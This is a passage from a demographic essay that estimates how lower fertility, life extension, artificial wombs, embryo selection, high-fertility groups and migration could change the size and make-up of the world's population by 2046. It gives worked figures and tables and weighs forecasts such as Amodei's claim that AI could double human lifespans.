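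Geruso and Spears found no country in their data where cohort fertility had fallen below 1.9 and later returned to replacement. Kearney and Levine (2025), in *Why Is Fertility So Low in High Income Countries?*, attribute low fertility to "shifting priorities", meaning that parenthood has become less central to adult life as norms have changed and alternatives have grown. If they are right, making children cheaper may not raise birth rates much, and AI could add to the alternatives. The research organisation RAND found that China's policies to raise births have not reversed its decline. Gietel-Basten and colleagues point to large populations where people regard about one child as ideal, so low fertility there isn't simply the result of obstacles a government could remove.

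Another reply is that groups with many children would eventually replace those with few. This objection is stronger against a figure as low as 100 million, which is 1.2% of the present world population. If groups of that combined size kept their numbers constant, the total could never fall below 100 million. If such groups grew by 0.5% a year, they would multiply fourfold by 2300, so they would need to make up only 0.3% of humanity today to keep the total at 100 million in that year. Some of them might also be hard for AI to influence. Hess notes that the Amish have the highest fertility of any group in the United States, and that fertility is highest among Amish who avoid phones completely.

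This isn't guaranteed either, because the groups would have to keep having many children, and most of those children would have to stay, for about nine generations. Fertility in rural Iran fell from more than eight children per woman to about two in a single generation, and many children leave the communities they grew up in. Extinction or near-extinction through low fertility would require every group, including very small ones, to have too few children for centuries. That seems unlikely, but the population could fall to one or two billion even if some groups didn't follow that pattern.

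### What a large effect would do by 2046

Over twenty years, a fall in births would reduce the number of schoolchildren by a much larger percentage than the total population. The table below shows the effect of fewer births from 2027 onwards, compared with the UN's central projection of about 9.4 billion people in the mid-2040s and 132 million births a year. It assumes that 96% of children survive.

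| World births compared with the projection | Population in 2046 | Children aged 5 to 14 in 2046 |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 9.4 billion | 1,270 million |
| 5% lower | 9.3 billion | 1,200 million |
| 22% lower | 8.8 billion | 990 million |
| Falling evenly to 50% lower by 2046 | 8.8 billion | 950 million |
| 50% lower from the start | 8.1 billion | 630 million |

(The totals are higher than in the earlier calculations with US Census Bureau data, because the UN starts with more people and expects them to live longer.)

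A 5% fall is roughly what would happen if Myers and Hooper's larger estimate applied to the whole world at once. A 22% fall is about half a child per woman, the same reduction as in the UN's low-fertility scenario (Nater 2024, *UN population scenarios*). American fertility has fallen by the same amount since 2007, but that took 17 years and probably had several causes.

If births halved gradually, the world would have about 7% fewer people in 2046 than projected, but 25% fewer children aged 5 to 14. The first smaller classes would start school in about 2032, because the children who will turn five in 2031 are being born in 2026. By 2046, there would be more than a third fewer five-year-olds than projected. Many schools would have to close or merge, even though the world's population would still be larger than it is today.

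## How fast population could grow with longer lives or more births

Longer lives or more births could make the world's population grow faster than projected, but more births could add more people over twenty years. If all deaths stopped in 2026, the world would have about 1.5 billion more people in 2046 than the UN expects. If births doubled and people kept dying at ordinary rates, it would have about 2.5 billion more.

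### If nobody died

Suppose nobody dies from mid-2026 onwards and births stay at 132 million a year. The population in 2046 would be:

8.30 billion + 20 × 0.132 billion = 10.94 billion

That is 16% more than the 9.4 billion in the UN's central projection. Average growth would be 1.4% a year, slower than in the 1970s and 1980s, when people died much younger than they do now.

Ending death would change the world's population little by 2046 because, at ordinary death rates, roughly 83% of people alive today will still be alive then. Half of the world's population is under about 31, and only 0.8% of people die each year. The effect would be much larger by 2100, when a world without deaths would have 18 billion people, compared with 10.2 billion in the UN's projection.

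Some women who would have died young would survive to have children, but few women die at the ages when most have children, so this would probably add only a few tens of millions of births. A treatment that also kept women fertile would add far more. About a billion women are over 50. If they had children at the same average rate as women aged 15 to 49 do now, there would be 66 million more births a year, or 1.3 billion over twenty years.

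Nobody expects death to end in 2026, and a later date leaves less time for the survivors to accumulate. The UN's figures imply that annual deaths will rise from about 64 million now to something like 86 million in 2046, which gives these results:

| Year in which deaths stop | Deaths avoided by 2046 | Population in 2046 |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 1.5 billion | 10.9 billion |
| 2031 | 1.2 billion | 10.6 billion |
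| 2036 | 0.8 billion | 10.2 billion |
| 2041 | 0.4 billion | 9.8 billion |

### The record pace of life expectancy

Life expectancy at birth is the average age people would reach if one year's death rates applied throughout their lives. Oeppen and Vaupel (2002), in *Broken limits to life expectancy*, found that the highest life expectancy in any country had risen by three months per year for 160 years. Experts had repeatedly and wrongly declared that a ceiling was near. Vaupel, Villavicencio and Bergeron-Boucher (2021), in *Demographic perspectives on the rise of longevity*, give almost the same pace, nearly 2.5 years per decade since about 1840.

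Global life expectancy has risen faster than that, as poorer countries caught up. According to Statistics Times, it rose from 46.4 years in 1950 to 73.8 in 2026, an average of 0.36 years per year. Since 1995 the pace has been slower, at about 0.29.

Record life expectancy may not have risen as steadily as Oeppen and Vaupel thought. *Will life expectancy increase indefinitely by three months every year?*, from the French demographic institute INED, re-examines the data and finds that life expectancy rose more slowly when the gains came from treating heart disease than when they came from controlling infections.

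The biodemographer Jay Olshansky and colleagues made a stronger case for a slowdown in 2024, using data for 1990 to 2019 from the countries where people live longest. Average life expectancy rose over that period but maximum lifespan did not, according to Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Life expectancy may be reaching upper limits—for now* (2024). The magazine sportärztezeitung reports that improvements in life expectancy were slowing, and that Olshansky's team thinks at most 15% of women and 5% of men are likely to reach 100. The team considers radical life extension unlikely this century without a way to slow ageing itself. Olshansky told TIME that the gains from clean water, vaccines and better surgery are nearly exhausted.

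A slowdown is what we should expect from the way death rates rise with age. Saving a baby adds about seventy years of life, while saving an 85-year-old adds only a few. Among adults in rich countries, the death rate doubles with roughly every eight years of age. If medicine halved everyone's death rate, a 68-year-old would face the risk that a 60-year-old faces now, so life expectancy would rise by only about eight years. To raise it by 75 years in this way, death rates would have to fall by a factor of:

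2^(75 ÷ 8) ≈ 660

Medicine is unlikely to double lifespans by treating one disease after another. It would have to make the risk of death rise less steeply with age.

A single halving of death rates everywhere in 2026 would leave perhaps 0.5 to 0.7 billion more people alive in 2046, between a third and a half of the effect of abolishing death.

Much of that gain would need no new science. *Investments in health and mortality reduction to address population decline* calculates that if China had Japan's death rates, its population in 2050 would be 1,413 million instead of the 1,327 million that the UN projected. An immediate rise to replacement fertility would increase it more, to 1,511 million. But in Bulgaria, where people die younger than in most of Europe, Japanese death rates would add more people than replacement fertility would.

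### A population that stops ageing

The demographers Leonid Gavrilov and Natalia Gavrilova modelled in 2010 how Sweden's population would change if people stopped ageing. *Overcoming Population Arguments to Living Longer*, by More, summarises their results. Sweden had 9 million people in 2005, and without any change the model population falls by a third by 2105. In one scenario, the risk of death stops rising at age 60. The median lifespan rises from 84 to 134 years for men and from 88 to 180 for women, but the population grows by only 22% in a century. If rejuvenation starts at 40 instead, the population grows by 47%, or about 0.4% a year.

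One reason for this slow growth is that people who do not age still die of accidents, infections and other causes. If half of all women live for another 120 years after turning 60, their annual death rate is about:

0.693 ÷ 120 = 0.58%

(The 0.693 is the natural logarithm of 2.) The other reason is low fertility. When each generation is smaller than the last, the number of births keeps falling, and the population can grow only if longer lives more than make up for that. A country with high fertility would grow much faster under the same assumptions, so the Swedish figures are not a forecast for the world.

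### The claim that AI could double lifespans

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, thinks lives could lengthen much faster than they ever have. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he predicts that powerful AI will do nearly everything biologists do, including designing and directing experiments, and so fit 50 to 100 years of progress into 5 to 10. Life expectancy almost doubled in the twentieth century, from about 40 years to 75, so Amodei considers it "on trend" for this compressed century of progress to double it again, to 150. On an aggressive timeline, this would happen 7 to 12 years after the essay, between 2031 and 2036.

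The trend doesn't really support a life expectancy of 150. At Oeppen and Vaupel's pace, life expectancy would rise by 25 years in a century, not the 75 needed. Even a repeat of the twentieth century's 35-year gain would raise it only to about 110. Amodei acknowledges that slowing ageing is biologically different from preventing early deaths, but expects human science to continue the trend by some means.

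Amodei also cites drugs that extend the maximum lifespan of rats by 25 to 50% and turtles that live for 200 years. The turtles show that a long life is biologically possible, but results in rats may not carry over to humans. Eating much less lengthens the lives of rats and mice considerably, but only one of two long studies in rhesus monkeys found that monkeys on a restricted diet lived longer.

Testing treatments also takes time. Amodei argues that clinical trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work, so researchers need huge numbers of patients to detect any benefit. Regulators approved the COVID-19 vaccines, which worked very well, in nine months. An article in Transformer, a publication about AI, objects that much of the data needed to cure cancer does not exist yet and has to accumulate at the pace of natural ageing, which more intelligence cannot speed up.

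Amodei is right about drugs with large effects, at least in old people. Roughly one in ten 85-year-olds dies within a year. If 1,000 of them took a placebo and 1,000 took a drug that halved the death rate, about 100 would die in the first group and 50 in the second, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. But such a trial wouldn't show whether the drug can keep a 40-year-old alive to 150. For that, Amodei hopes for reliable biomarkers, which measure how fast a body is ageing, so that researchers needn't wait for people to die.

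Human trials have not yet found anything close to such a drug. The PEARL trial, which reported in 2025, gave healthy older adults a placebo or one of two low weekly doses of rapamycin, a drug that makes mice live longer. After 48 weeks, rapamycin had not reduced the fat around their organs, the trial's main measure, although women on the higher dose had gained some lean tissue. The trial was too small and short to detect an effect on lifespan.

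Amodei repeated the prediction at the World Economic Forum in January 2025, calling a doubling "not at all crazy" and saying it might come in five to ten years, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Sees AI-Powered Advances Doubling Human Lifespans*. Amodei's more recent statements are about diseases. *Anthropic CEO says AI could cure most major diseases within next decade* (Mion, 2026) reports a forecast of cures for most diseases in five to ten years. The forecast came with news that Anthropic's model Claude had discovered a molecular machine that may be a new way of editing genes.

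In November 2026 Amodei said in a video for investors that cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness would be "relics of the past" in less than a decade. *Can AI cure cancer?* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Germany's former health minister Karl Lauterbach called this impossible and that several doctors also objected. *AI To End Cancer, Alzheimer's & Heart Disease?* (Shrivastav) reports that drug company executives made the narrower point that AI cannot bypass clinical trials and regulatory approval. Anthropic was about to go public, which is a reason for caution about the forecast, though Amodei had made similar ones for two years.

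Suppose Amodei is right about the diseases. Cancer, heart disease and strokes cause roughly 30 million deaths a year, nearly half the world's total. If these diseases disappeared in 2036, at most about 400 million more people would be alive in 2046, or 4% of the projected population. The true number would be lower, because many of those saved would be old and would soon die of something else. This is also why Olshansky thinks slowing ageing would extend life more than curing diseases one at a time.

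### Why nobody will turn 150 by 2046

Someone who turns 150 in 2046 must have been born in 1896. *Self‐Giving and Reflections on Life Extension* notes that Jeanne Calment, the oldest person whose age researchers have verified, lived to 122. Nobody known to be alive today is that old. Even if a perfect treatment for ageing arrived tomorrow, a 122-year-old alive now would be only 142 in 2046 and would not turn 150 until 2054.

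Amodei concedes in a footnote that we might double the human lifespan within five to ten years without knowing it yet. Statisticians could notice a change sooner if death rates among people in their 80s and 90s collapsed. Life expectancy calculated from that year's rates would jump at once, much as the total fertility rate responds immediately to a fall in births. But a life expectancy of 150 would depend on guesses about death rates at ages nobody has reached. A life-extending treatment might stop working after thirty years, or have side effects that appear only after fifty.

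A lifespan of 150 would therefore have almost no effect of its own on the population in 2046. The effect of longer lives by then depends on how many people who would have died between now and 2046 are still alive, regardless of whether they go on to live to 100 or to 1,000.

### The fastest growth from births

World population growth peaked at about 2.3% a year in 1963. It had slowed to roughly 1.2% by the start of the 2000s and was 0.8% in the year to October 2025, according to DataReportal's *Digital 2026*. If it returned to 2.3% now and stayed there, the world would have 13.1 billion people in 2046.

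Individual countries have grown much faster. In Kenya around 1980, when women had about eight children each, births exceeded deaths by nearly 4% of the population each year. A population growing at 4% a year doubles in about 17 years. The Hutterites, a North American religious community that had very large families and rejected birth control, grew slightly faster than 4% a year, from 443 people in 1880 to 8,542 in 1950, with few converts.

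The number of children per woman, the share of them who survive and the length of a generation together set this ceiling. In Kenya many children died young, so replacement fertility was about 2.6, and the average age at childbearing was about 29. The formula that tested Kak's forecast of 100 million people then gives:

ln(8 ÷ 2.6) ÷ 29 = 1.12 ÷ 29 = 3.9% a year

With today's better child survival, the same fertility would make the population grow about 4.6% a year. The demographer John Bongaarts estimated that women who were sexually active throughout their fertile years and didn't use contraception or breastfeed would have about 15 children on average. The population would then grow nearly 7% a year and double every ten years, which no society has come close to.

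These long-run rates assume that daughters grow up and have children of their own, but hardly any girls born in a new baby boom will have done so by 2046. The table therefore shows how fast the population could grow through births to women who are already alive, if births rose in 2027 and stayed at the new level. It assumes that 96% of children survive, except where it assumes that nobody dies.

| Births per year | Children per woman, roughly | Population in 2046 at ordinary death rates | Population in 2046 if nobody dies |
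|---|---|---|---|
| 132 million | 2.3 | 9.4 billion | 10.9 billion |
| 264 million | 4.6 | 11.9 billion | 13.6 billion |
| 396 million | 7 | 14.5 billion | 16.2 billion |
| 459 million | 8 | 15.7 billion | 17.5 billion |

If women everywhere had children at Kenya's record rate, the world's population would nearly double in twenty years. There are enough women for this to be biologically possible, but most people in most countries would have to want, or be forced into, families three or four times as large as they have now. Romania nearly doubled its births for one year by banning abortion, but the effect soon faded.

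The American baby boom is a more useful precedent for a voluntary rise. US fertility rose from about 2.3 children per woman in 1940 to nearly 3.8 in 1957, an increase of almost two-thirds in 17 years. If world fertility rose as fast for 17 years, starting from about the same level, births would average around a third above projections, and the population in 2046 would be about 10.2 billion, 9% above the UN's projection. For this to happen, fertility would have to rise in nearly every country after decades of decline.

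### Artificial wombs and automated childcare

If artificial wombs could carry babies from conception to birth, births would no longer require women who are willing to become pregnant. Robots that could look after children would do much of the work that makes large families hard. Together, these technologies would also remove the ceiling on growth rates, because the number of births would depend on how many machines people built and ran rather than on how many women there are or how long girls take to grow up.

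Doubling world births with artificial wombs would take about 100 million of them in constant use, since each could produce at most one baby every nine months. That is roughly the number of motor vehicles the world makes in a year. After ten years there would be about 1.3 billion extra children, and caring for them would take another 260 million robots if each robot could look after five children.

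An AI-run economy might be able to build all this, but somebody would still have to want the children. Current research on artificial wombs aims instead to help premature babies survive. In 2017 a team at the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia kept very premature lambs alive for up to four weeks in sealed bags of fluid. The lambs' hearts pumped blood through the umbilical cord to a device that added oxygen. The lambs were about as developed as a human fetus at about 23 weeks, and the researchers hope to help babies born that early. In September 2023 advisers to the US Food and Drug Administration met to discuss what a first human trial would require.

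Other scientists have worked on the start of pregnancy. A group at Israel's Weizmann Institute reported in 2021 that it had grown mouse embryos in rotating glass bottles from day 5 to day 11 of a pregnancy that normally lasts about 20. After that the embryos were too large to get enough oxygen without a blood supply. Researchers have kept human embryos alive in the laboratory for about 13 days, and many countries prohibit going beyond 14. Neither kind of experiment covers about twenty weeks in the middle of a human pregnancy, when most of the organs form.

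The machines would also need eggs. Doctors can usually collect only ten or fifteen from a woman in one round of treatment, so a very large programme would have to make eggs from other cells, which would also make genetic selection much easier. Researchers at Oregon Health & Science University made human eggs from skin cells in 2025, but only about 9% of those they fertilised developed for six days, and the resulting embryos had abnormal chromosomes.

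AI could speed up much of this research, but it couldn't shorten the final tests. A trial of a complete artificial pregnancy takes nine months, and finding out whether the children develop normally takes years, although a government that didn't care about safety could skip the follow-up.

Automated childcare could arrive sooner, and people could use it without any change in how babies are born. It probably would not raise fertility much, because many couples with one child or none say they want small families, and help with childcare would not change that. Parents may also not want a machine to bring up their children. If they were willing to use one, the number of willing mothers would still limit births, but the table above shows that this limit is very high.

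Neither technology would make children grow up faster. If 100 million artificial wombs began operating in early 2036, the population in 2046 would be about 10.7 billion instead of 9.4 billion, and all the additional people would be under ten.

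## How fast the make-up of a population can change

A trait can become more common in a population because more babies are born with it, because people who have it move in, or because people already alive acquire it. Change through births and deaths, which demographers call cohort turnover, is slow, and arithmetic puts a strict limit on how much of it can happen in twenty years. Migration can transform a small country in that time, but it doesn't change the make-up of the world's population. Demography doesn't limit how fast living people can take up a new drug, device or habit, which they can do within months.

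### The turnover limit

Imagine a trait that people can get only at birth, such as a genetic change that works only in embryos. If every baby has it from a certain date, then after T years:

share with the trait = survivors of the last T years' births ÷ total population

The real share can be lower if some parents refuse, but it can't be higher, because nobody born before the start has the trait. Children who inherit it from their parents don't raise the limit, since they were also born after the start.

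At 132 million births a year, the world would have 2,640 million babies in twenty years, and about 96% of them would be alive in 2046. The UN projects 9,488 million people for July of that year, according to Statistics Times' *World population* (2026). So the limit is:

2,640 × 0.96 ÷ 9,488 = 27%

UN age tables give nearly the same answer. *How many children under 5 worldwide?* (Liu, 2024) lists 2,643 million people under 20 in 2030 and 2,613 million in 2050. These figures suggest about 2,620 million in 2046, or 27.6% of the world population.

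The limit was slightly higher in the recent past, when the world was younger. The age table in Visic's *Population Pyramids for the World and 195 Countries* lists 2,666 million people under 20 in 2026, or 32% of the world's population. If every baby since 2006 had been born with a new trait, about two-thirds of humanity would still lack it.

Turnover is much slower in countries with few births. Twenty years of births at Japan's 2025 level would produce 13.4 million people, and Statistics Times' *Japan Population (LIVE)* projects a total population of 107.9 million in 2046, so people born in those years could make up at most 12% of it. The UN expects China to lose 204 million people between 2024 and 2054 (South China Morning Post, 2024), which implies a population of roughly 1.3 billion in 2046. Twenty years of births at China's 2025 level would produce 158 million people, also about 12%.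 In Niger, by contrast, half the population is younger than 15.7, so a trait that every baby had could reach half the country in about sixteen years.

A later start lowers the limit in proportion:

| First babies with the trait | World, if every baby has it | World, if uptake rises evenly to every baby by 2046 | Japan, if every baby has it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 27% | 13% | 12% |
| 2031 | 20% | 10% | 9% |
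| 2036 | 13% | 7% | 6% |
| 2041 | 7% | 3% | 3% |

The figures in the middle column are half those in the column before it because uptake that rises steadily from zero to 100% averages 50%. New technologies more often spread along an S-shaped curve, slowly at first and again at the end, but the average is still 50% if the curve is symmetrical.

Nearly everyone with the trait in 2046 would also be a child. Even if every baby born from 2026 onward had it, the only adults with it would be those aged 18 and 19, about 260 million of the world's 7.1 billion adults, or 3.6%. Almost all voters, parents, soldiers and scientists would lack it.

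A baby boom would speed up turnover. If births doubled, the limit for 2046 would be about 43%, or 5.1 billion new people in a population of 11.9 billion. Longer lives would slow turnover, because more people from older cohorts would still be alive. If nobody died, the new cohorts would make up only 24% of the world's population.

### Choosing embryos

Embryo selection is the main kind of genetic enhancement on sale today. In IVF, a clinic fertilises several of a woman's eggs in the laboratory and transfers one of the embryos to her womb. For years, clinics have tested embryos for extra chromosomes and single-gene diseases. A few American companies now also calculate polygenic scores, which add up the small effects of thousands of genetic variants to predict a trait. CBS News' *A fertility start-up offering embryo testing says it helps parents* reports that Nucleus Genomics says it can screen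 embryos for about 2,000 hereditary diseases and make predictions about height, hair colour and intelligence.

Hardly anyone uses these scores so far. Michigan Public's *These companies help parents try to pick their babies' traits* (2026) reports that the companies have scored thousands of embryos for hundreds of prospective parents, and have helped create dozens of babies, possibly hundreds. Five hundred babies would be about four for every million born worldwide in a single year. The service can cost as much as $50,000, plus thousands more for IVF. Martschenko and Trejo (2026), in *New tech allows parents to 'score' IVF embryos for desirable traits*, report that Britain, Germany and France have banned it, though with loopholes.

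Use of embryo selection could rise a great deal and still be small, because it requires IVF. IVF accounted for 76,897 American births in 2016, or 1.9% of the total, according to a document published by the Senate Judiciary Committee (2024). *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, an online cost-benefit analysis based mainly on data from 2016 and 2017, gives about 10% as the likely upper limit on the share of Americans who would ever go through IVF, because the process is so burdensome.

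The gain for each child depends on how many embryos there are to choose from and how good the score is. For IQ, which has a standard deviation of 15 points, the expected advantage of the top-scoring embryo over a randomly chosen one is roughly:

gain = i × 15 × √(v ÷ 2)

Here v is the share of the variation in IQ that the score can predict. The formula divides it by two because genetic variance among embryos from the same parents is only about half that among unrelated people. The number i is how many standard deviations the best of several random draws lies above the average. It is 1.16 for five embryos and 1.54 for ten.

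If the score predicted a third of the variation, choosing the best of ten embryos would add 1.54 × 15 × 0.41 = 9 IQ points. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* gives the same figure as the upper bound for selection based on common genetic variants. The best score available in 2016 would have added about 3 points. Among real IVF patients, who often have few usable embryos and lose some of those, the expected gain was only 0.4 to 0.7 points.

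Scores have improved since then. Radar Digital's *Nucleus Genomics offers embryo selection by estimated IQ* reports that Nucleus's model projects a difference of 14.3 IQ points among ten embryos. If that is the gap between the highest and the lowest, the gain from selection is half that, about 7 points, because parents who don't choose get an average embryo rather than the worst one.

Many geneticists doubt such predictions. Susan Klugman, a former president of the American College of Medical Genetics and Genomics, told NPR that the evidence does not support the scores' accuracy, safety or clinical value, especially for IQ. Parents might also choose an embryo prone to a disease that the test missed. The companies say they have carefully validated their estimates. *What Genetic Testing Can (and Cannot) Do* (Porneso, 2026) describes scientists as divided, while professional organisations call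 the companies' promises premature.

Polygenic scores partly measure social circumstances, which limits their use in choosing embryos. Martschenko and Trejo explain that genetically similar people tend to live in the same regions and have similar incomes, so a score can predict success at school for reasons unrelated to biology. Embryos from the same couple would grow up in the same home, so that part of the score doesn't help parents choose between them. The scores also work badly for people without European ancestry, who are most of the world's population.

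The evidence on disease is mixed too. Astral Codex Ten's *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection* gives an example in which choosing the best of five embryos cuts the risk of type 2 diabetes from 30% to 20%. USC Dornsife's *Embryo selection aimed at ensuring health, intelligence of children scrutinized* describes a study that modelled choosing among ten embryos. For most of the diseases it covered, the study found a very small and highly uncertain reduction in risk. These results are compatible because diabetes is unusually common. Halving the risk of a disease that affects one person in a hundred would spare only one child in two hundred. Nobody can check the predictions directly yet, because the first baby chosen with a polygenic score was born in 2020 and is now about six.

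Suppose the critics are wrong and every selected child gains 7 points. The effect on the world's average IQ in 2046 would be:

| Share of babies selected, 2026 to 2046 | Share of the world's population in 2046 | Rise in the world's average IQ |
|---|---|---|
| 1.9% (the US share of births from IVF in 2016) | 0.5% | 0.04 points |
| 10% | 2.7% | 0.2 points |
| All | 27% | 1.9 points |

In many countries, average scores on IQ tests rose by about three points per decade during much of the twentieth century without any genetic selection.

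Averages may understate the importance of selection, because a few exceptionally able people can have a large influence. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* suggests that if IVF patients could choose among hundreds of embryos, their children would come to dominate elite positions. But the children would have to grow up first, and hardly any of them will have finished university by 2046.

### Eggs from other cells, and gene editing

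If laboratories could turn skin cells into healthy eggs, women would no longer need hormone injections and an operation to have their eggs collected. More people might then use selection, and they would have far more embryos to choose from. But choosing from 500 embryos instead of ten would only double the gain, from 7 points to 14, because the best of 500 lies 3.04 standard deviations above the average, compared with 1.54 for the best of ten. Human eggs made from skin cells have not yet produced healthy embryos.

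Gene editing changes an embryo's DNA directly, so it can add variants that neither parent has. It is best suited to diseases caused by a single gene. Thousands of variants affect a trait like intelligence, so each edit would add very little. Researchers also often don't know which variants cause the trait and which just tend to occur alongside those that do. Selection works with either kind, but editing works only with variants that cause the trait. Every edit also risks damaging the DNA somewhere else.

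In 2018 the scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls from embryos he had edited, and a Chinese court later sent him to prison. D'Agostino (2026), in *Optimized Offspring*, thinks editing could tie cultural and biological evolution more closely together, but considers its effects on the species unclear. Population turnover limits how large those effects could be by 2046. Even if every embryo were successfully edited from today, 73% of the people alive that year would be unedited.

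### Breeding several generations in the laboratory

The philosopher Nick Bostrom and the researcher Carl Shulman looked for a faster method. In *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2014), they concluded that embryo selection alone would probably not have drastic effects within fifty years. Combining it with eggs and sperm made from stem cells could have very large ones, because a laboratory could then breed one generation after another without waiting for anybody to grow up. The procedure, iterated embryo selection, would work like this:

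1. Create a batch of embryos, read their DNA and pick those with the highest scores.
2. Take stem cells from the chosen embryos and turn them into eggs and sperm.
3. Fertilise the eggs to make a new batch of embryos.
4. Repeat these steps as often as needed, then transfer the final embryos to women's wombs.

The philosopher Robert Sparrow described much the same idea in *In vitro eugenics* (Sparrow, 2013).

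Repeating embryo selection over several generations changes traits more than picking once from a huge batch. Even the best of 500 embryos has only the variants that its two parents carried. When the best embryos of one batch become the parents of the next, their variants combine in new ways, and the new batch varies around a higher average. Livestock breeders have changed animals this way for centuries. EA Forum's *Iterated embryo selection* says the method could in theory raise heritable traits by several standard deviations. Nobody knows whether a person so far outside the natural range would be healthy.

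Forecasters on the website Metaculus gave 2033 as their median date for the first birth from eggs or sperm made from stem cells. If iterated selection worked as soon as that happened, and each generation took six months, twelve generations would be complete in 2039. Twelve ordinary human generations take more than 300 years. The first babies from this process would be born in 2040, turn six in 2046 and reach adulthood in 2058.

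AI might speed up the laboratory work, but that would not help much by 2046. If the technique worked perfectly today, twelve generations would still take six years, and the resulting children would be about thirteen in 2046. Skipping most of the generations would make the children a few years older in 2046, but much less different from other people. This matters to people who hope that genetic enhancement will produce scientists clever enough to manage the arrival of advanced AI, because on most current forecasts the AI will come first.

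Many parents may not want to test embryos for intelligence. In three surveys, between 13% and 28% of people approved of it. Shulman and Bostrom point out that approval of IVF was similarly low until the first IVF baby was born in 1978, then rose sharply. Opinion could change just as quickly again, but a change in 2040 would affect only babies born after that.

### Groups with large families

Groups can also grow because their members have more children than other people do. The fastest-growing examples are small religious communities. Elizabethtown College's *Amish Population Profile 2026* (2026) estimates that there are 421,200 Amish people in North America, up from 318,390 in 2017. Israel's ultra-Orthodox Jews, or Haredim, numbered about 1,452,000 in 2025, compared with 750,000 in 2009, according to Cahaner and Malach (2025), in *Annual Statistical Report on Ultra-Orthodox (Haredi) Society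 in Israel*. If they keep growing at the same pace:

| Group | Growth per year | Doubling time | Population in 2046 | Share of the world in 2046 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amish | 3.2% | 22 years | 0.8 million | 0.008% |
| Haredim in Israel | 4.2% | 17 years | 3.5 million | 0.036% |

Together they would be less than one person in 2,000.

These growth rates are uncertain. Elizabethtown College says the Amish population doubles about every 20 years, but its own estimates for 2017 to 2026 imply 22 years, and its figures for the past year alone imply 28. Donnermeyer (2015), in *Doubling Time and Population Increase of the Amish*, complained that people often cite a doubling time without saying where it comes from, and that some estimates count church districts instead of people. This matters because the number of districts has grown by 39% since 2017, while the number of people has grown by 32%.

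Haredi growth may be slowing. Fertility fell from 7.5 children per woman in 2003–2005 to 6.5 in 2021–2023. Ynetnews' *One in eight Israelis is Haredi; decline in birth rates continues* reports a different institute's figure of 6.1, the lowest in 43 years. That institute counted only 1.26 million Haredim in late 2024.

Growth also depends on how many children stay in the group. Amish families have five or more children on average, and at least 85% of them join the church as young adults. With six children per woman, a generation of 28 years and 98% of children surviving, the long-run growth rate is about:

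ln(6 × 0.98 × 0.85 ÷ 2) ÷ 28 = 3.3% a year

If only half the children stayed, it would be 1.4%. A commenter on the blog Overcoming Bias argued that high-fertility groups won't take over because so many of their children become more secular. Others replied that the share of Amish children who leave has been falling. The commenters also disagreed about whether the early Christians, who are said to have doubled every 40 years for three centuries, grew through large families or converts.

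A small, fast-growing group would add little to the world total over twenty years. A group that makes up 1% of humanity today and grows by 4% a year would be just under 2% in 2046. At the biological maximum of nearly 7% a year, it would be about 3.5%. To become a majority by then, it would have to grow by more than 20% a year, which is possible only if most of its new members are converts.

The effects can be much larger within one country, and larger still among its young people. Haredim were 10% of Israel's population in 2009 and are about 14% now. *Haredim in Israel 2050*, from the Israel Democracy Institute, gives two projections for their share in 2050, 22% and 24.4%. Haredim make up 23.5% of the people Israel designates for military service, and that share should reach 40% by 2050.

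Differences in fertility between continents have changed the make-up of the world's population more than any sect has. Visic's figures show that Africa's population has grown by 91% since 2000 and Europe's by 2%. Africa's share of the total rose from 13.5% to 19.1%, while Europe's fell from 11.8% to 9.0%. These changes are large by demographic standards, and they took 26 years.

### Migration

Migration can change a country much faster, because new arrivals do not have to grow up first. Two Gulf states, Qatar (392%) and the United Arab Emirates (231%), top Visic's list of population growth by country between 2000 and 2026. Qatar grew from about 640,000 people to 3.17 million, or by 6.3% a year, faster than the Amish or the Haredim.

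Migrant workers account for most of this growth, as the age structure shows. Only 15% of people in Qatar are under 15, and fewer than 2% are 65 or over. Oman and Angola both grew by 148% over the same period, but 44% of Angola's population is under 15, compared with only 24% of Oman's. Angola grew through births, while Oman also brought in large numbers of adults.

Turnover alone could not have changed the make-up of these countries this much. Even if everyone who lived in Qatar in 2000 were still there, they would be only a fifth of the population today, so at least four-fifths have arrived or been born since. Worldwide, people born since 2000 make up about 41% of the population.

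Emigration can also shrink a country's population quickly. The Marshall Islands, a Pacific state whose citizens can live and work in the United States, has lost 31% of its population since 2000, or about 1.4% a year. That is faster than the world's population would shrink in the first twenty years without any births. A third of the remaining population is under 15, so a lack of children did not cause the decline.

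However, migration only moves people between countries, so it does not directly change the world's population or the number of people worldwide who speak a certain language or carry a certain gene. It can affect these numbers only indirectly, for example if migrants have fewer children than they would have had at home. The record increases also come from small countries. An increase like Qatar's would take China from 1.4 billion people to nearly 7 billion, which would require most of the rest of the world to move there.

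### Traits that people acquire during life

Vaccination shows how quickly a biological change can spread when it does not depend on birth. Mass vaccination against COVID-19 began in December 2020, and by the end of 2021 more than half of the world's people had received at least one dose. A vaccine that worked only in newborns would have reached 1.6% of the world's people in its first year.

New habits can spread quickly even in groups that resist them. Many Haredi rabbis oppose the internet, but the share of Haredi adults who use it rose from 28% in 2008–2009 to 69% in 2024, according to Cahaner and Malach. The group's rapid growth cannot fully explain this rise, because the share would have reached only about 63% if every Haredi who became an adult during that time had gone online and nobody older had changed their behaviour. People can also gain or lose the desire for children during their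 lives, which is why birth rates can change much faster than genes.

A pill, a brain implant or an AI companion could therefore reach most of humanity by 2046, even if it were invented in 2040. Cost, manufacturing, regulation and demand would limit its spread. A brain implant would also require surgeons. Operating on all 8.3 billion people alive today within twenty years would take 415 million operations a year, more than the number of major operations now performed worldwide each year. Surgical robots might remove that limit, since it depends on the supply of surgeons rather than on births or deaths.

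The turnover limit does not apply to some genetic changes either. Doctors already treat sickle cell disease by removing a patient's blood stem cells, editing them and putting them back. Such treatments change only some of the body's cells, so the patient's children do not inherit the edit. But a safe and cheap version could in principle spread as fast as a vaccine.

The turnover limit still applies to traits that are set during development. Editing the genes that influence height would not make a forty-year-old taller, because adult bones have stopped growing. The same may be true of many genes that affect intelligence, if they act while the brain is forming, but this is uncertain because adults continue to learn and drugs can change how their brains work. If AI helped scientists find a way to reopen development in adults, traits that now have to be changed in the embryo could be changed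 without waiting for a new generation.

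## Replacement by machines rather than by other people

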